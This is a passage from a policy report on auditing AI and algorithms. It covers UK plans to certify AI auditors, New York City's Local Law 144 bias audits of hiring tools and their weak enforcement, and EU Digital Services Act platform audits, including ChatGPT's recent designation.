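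One way to check auditors is to certify or register them individually. Certification usually follows training in a subject. Registration checks someone's existing skills and experience against a professional standard, as in law or dentistry. If a bank hires a registered auditor, it knows that the person has met a minimum standard, and a professional body could strike the auditor off for misconduct. But even a skilled auditor can do poor work if their firm allows three days for work that needs three weeks.

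Another option is to certify the methods auditors use. A testing firm might have its procedure for measuring bias certified against a technical standard, so that two firms using the procedure on the same system should get similar results. DSIT expects this to make services more consistent and help British firms sell abroad. Its main worry is that best practice is still changing, so certification could give a false impression of consensus and discourage firms from improving their methods. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on average. At the recent pace of model releases, a method that took a year to certify could be three model generations out of date by the time it was approved.

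The remaining option is to accredit the firms, as UKAS already does for certifiers of AI management systems. Accreditation covers things an individual can't control, such as supervision and protection against conflicts of interest. However, an accreditation body needs a standard to assess firms against, and AI assurance firms do such different work that DSIT thinks general requirements would be hard to write.

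DSIT decided to start with people because it considers the market too young for the other two options to work fully, though it also thinks setting up a regulated professional body straight away would be premature. Its model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard of competence and separate specialisms. That structure would suit AI, where someone who is good at reading board minutes may not know how to attack a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues similarly want accreditation for frontier auditors to have several tiers and endorsements for specialities.

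Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, supports the case for specialisms among AI auditors. All of them need to understand risks, regulation and the sector they work in, but those who examine governance need more leadership and strategy skills, and those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use, and firms that do so also decide when their own auditors are competent.

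The first qualification will probably be for AI auditing, which DSIT considers relatively mature. The title "AI auditor" will need a careful definition, because no single exam could show that someone is good at everything the Ada Lovelace Institute calls an audit, from technical tests to regulatory inspections. An auditor's entry in a register should show the bank which of these jobs they are qualified to do.

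The consortium that DSIT promised started work in June 2026, chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group, listed three tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills for different assurance roles, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from their clients. These tasks prepare for a certification scheme, but in June there was still no agreed skills framework and no professional body to enforce one. DSIT has separately set aside £11 million for new assurance methods and tools.

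The consortium has its own conflicts of interest. BCS had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before it became chair, and it already sells certification. techUK represents companies that build, buy and deploy AI, many of which will be audited. It makes sense to consult these companies about the information map because they know best what records they keep, but they would benefit if the map required less information. The assurance providers who use the map should make the final decision on what they need.

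The code of ethics will be similarly limited as long as it is voluntary, because an auditor who breaks it can carry on working. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates for a false report, but even that threat had little effect until someone began visiting the plants to repeat the measurements.

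## What compulsory audits of algorithms have produced

In Gujarat, more honest audits led to less pollution because the regulator already punished the dirtiest plants. Two laws have required outside audits of algorithms for long enough to see whether something similar happens with software. New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires audits of automated hiring tools, since July 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first audit reports in late 2024.

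### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates and counts for more than any other factor in decisions to hire or promote them. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

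The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool puts forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

women's impact ratio = (40/100) / (50/100) = 0.8

American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test, and it can mislead when there are few applicants. With 100 applicants of each sex, a tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six by chance, but with 10,000 of each it would almost never do so.

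Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor counts how many members of each group score above the median for all applicants, which can hide differences among the highest scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. Both impact ratios are 1, yet an employer that interviews only the top ten would interview no women.

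The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. It examines the tool alone, even if the employer combines several tools or recruiters often overrule the tool's results.

Most employers rent these tools from vendors, but the law puts its duties on the employer, so an auditor hired by the imaginary bank might have no direct access to the vendor's software or training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

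### A search of 391 employers' websites

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). Only 14 of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City had posted an audit.

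These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law doesn't apply to an employer that uses no hiring tool, or that uses one but gives more weight to interviews. Other employers may have broken the law, for instance because they had never heard of it or decided to keep a bad result off their website. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

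In a companion study, researchers interviewed people who carry out these audits. The auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed, and feared that the law's loose wording would let employers choose only favourable data. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then didn't publish the audit. In their experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule, but only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8.

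Selective publication would explain that gap, but the auditors reported only impressions, and the published data can't prove it. Employers have a motive, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the $547,500 a year that one continuing violation costs at the maximum rate. A published ratio of 0.6 would give plaintiffs useful evidence, so a lawyer might reasonably conclude that breaking the audit law is less risky than obeying it.

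### What the published audits contain

By November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one kind of job. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The Cornell study's much more favorable result is compatible with this because it counted individual ratios, and one audit can contain many. However, the later sample was also larger.

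The ratios are often uncertain because in 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose another 50 people applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and their impact ratio 0.53. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing applicants. In the most extreme case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%.

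About one report in six used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. Some of these data were scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how the tool treats anyone, so auditors who accepted them as evidence did a bad audit. Other weaknesses come from the law. It allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so an employer could post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, often Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

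### How New York City enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations.

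New York State's audit of Local Law 144 enforcement found 17 potential violations where the city department had found one. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that they concerned the quality of the algorithm audits, the independence of the auditors, their data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement. The violations are only "potential" because nobody has fully investigated them. But the gap is hard to attribute to differences of judgement, especially as the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

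The choice of companies may matter even more. The department took the 32 from lists of employers that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union knew had published audits, so an employer that ignored the law altogether wouldn't be on them.

The department relied on complaints to find everyone else. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance if most calls don't reach the department.

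Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows such investigations and that the department rarely carries them out. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It cited limited resources and declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it may still look into some of them.

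Stricter enforcement would get more audits published and could deal with auditors who use random numbers. It wouldn't by itself make a tool fairer, because an employer that publishes a terrible ratio has still complied with Local Law 144. For there to be a remedy, a rejected applicant or a federal regulator would have to notice the ratio and bring a case under discrimination law. The city keeps no central collection of audits for them to search.

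### Opinions under the Digital Services Act

The DSA goes further because auditors have to say whether a company complies. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each service must undergo a yearly audit and pay for it (Google, 2025). Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round, from the wording of terms and conditions to the protection of children.

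For each obligation that applies, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or disclaims an opinion. If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend what to do (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The platform then publishes an implementation report describing how it will follow each recommendation or justifying not following it.

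The table's figures for services come from the Dutch magazine Compact, and those for individual obligations from KPMG (2026), which carries out some of these audits.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services due an audit | 19 | 23 |
| Reports with a negative conclusion | 18 | 19, with two reports not yet published |
| Obligations marked positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations marked positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
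| Obligations marked negative | 11% | 6% |

Nearly every service fails overall even though auditors mark most obligations positive, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that breaks one rule therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that breaks thirty. The percentage of obligations marked positive gives a missing contact address the same weight as a failure to protect children.

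KPMG describes the change between rounds as steady improvement. Some of the change may be improvement, but the second round included new services, and a negative conclusion also disappears if the next auditor declines to give an opinion.

### When auditors decline to judge

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children, elections or public health. Like the promises in an AI developer's safety framework, these duties are hard to audit because nobody has agreed what counts as enough. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports. Most auditors checked whether the platform had documented its process and linked each risk to some countermeasure. The auditors of Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer policies on when to assess a new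 feature before launch, but didn't say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

An industry group whose members include Deloitte, EY, KPMG and BDO advised auditors to withhold an opinion in many cases where the European Commission was already investigating the same obligation, because the Commission might hold evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers on systemic risk for this reason. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. This caution is understandable, but it leaves no outside opinion in the cases where the regulator already suspects a problem.

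When FTI Consulting audited the social network X, it gave negative conclusions on systemic risk despite the European Commission's open investigation. It found that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data risks but didn't give it to the auditor.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the rules were unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on anything the Commission was investigating. The two firms disagreed about whether an auditor should reach a conclusion during an investigation, so BDO's report neither confirms nor refutes FTI's findings. But someone who reads only BDO's report won't see FTI's negative conclusions, even though X never acted on FTI's recommendations.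 Changing auditors can be healthy, and some EU rules on financial audits require it, but in this case the company under audit chose the replacement.

In the third round, which platforms were still publishing in early December 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that reasoning. The lack of a remedy is due to Pornhub's refusal rather than a failure of the audit, and only a regulator or a court can make the platform change.

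### What the Commission did with the reports

The Commission can request information from a platform, investigate it and eventually fine it (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules. Albert explains that such decisions rest on the Commission's own findings, although an audit can add to the background. When it fined X, the Commission was still investigating the platform's compliance with the systemic risk duties on which FTI had criticised it a year earlier.

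In the first round of audits, KPMG disclaimed an opinion on AliExpress's compliance with its systemic risk duties. In July 2026 the Commission fined the marketplace €550 million for breaching those duties, after finding that it had done too little to stop the sale of unsafe and counterfeit goods. Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, reports that the company had until 20 October to submit a plan for fixing the problems. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate.

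None of the sources cited here links a fine to an auditor's finding. The Commission may use the reports privately to decide where to look. Platforms may also quietly fix the smaller faults that auditors point out, which is consistent with the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6%. But the clearest change in the platforms' own documents has followed guidance from the Commission. After it published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, most companies began to compare their practices with them, and Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks.

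If the Commission wants audits to contribute more, it could say whether an investigation justifies a disclaimer and require a new auditor to follow up every negative conclusion its predecessor reached. Neither change would depend on auditors getting better at judging systemic risk.

### ChatGPT's coming audits

OpenAI will soon have to commission these audits too, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because searching the web is one of the ways it can answer users' questions. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so there is no compulsory audit of ChatGPT yet.

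It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the audits will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the new duties apply to the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. If a teenager asks ChatGPT about self-harm and it replies without searching the web, an auditor might treat the conversation as outside the audit. Even for the search function, an auditor following the first round's approach would check that OpenAI had documented the risk of harmful answers, but might not test any.

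A chatbot can also be audited as part of a larger platform. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images of people that its chatbot Grok produced without their consent. In its latest risk assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that the assessment mostly discusses images made elsewhere. An auditor could point this out, but one who follows the industry group's advice would probably disclaim an opinion because of the investigation.

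### Whether harm fell

The New York audits don't show whether hiring has become less discriminatory. The number of tools in use is unknown, and employers may be withholding the worst results. If an employer's impact ratio for women rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the vendor may have improved the tool, or the employer may have pooled its data with other companies' or attracted different applicants. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it avoids these tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. Its applicants there now depend more on human recruiters, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish those recruiters' selection rates.

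The DSA reports have the same limitation. Scott and Jahangir note that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, but didn't make clear what share of all AI-generated videos this was. A higher number next year could mean that TikTok got better at finding these videos or that people uploaded more of them.

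Researchers would have to measure harm separately from the audits, as in Gujarat, to find out whether it fell. For hiring, they could send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or race. For platforms, they could open test accounts each year with a stated age of 13 and count the harmful videos each account receives.

Such measurements could contribute to two official studies. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these and other algorithmic tools affect employees, and the European Commission is collecting evidence for an evaluation of the DSA (*Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*). Both studies come after the audits began, so the researchers will need data from earlier years or from comparable places without such a law. A government planning a new audit requirement could avoid this problem by measuring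 the harm before the first audit.
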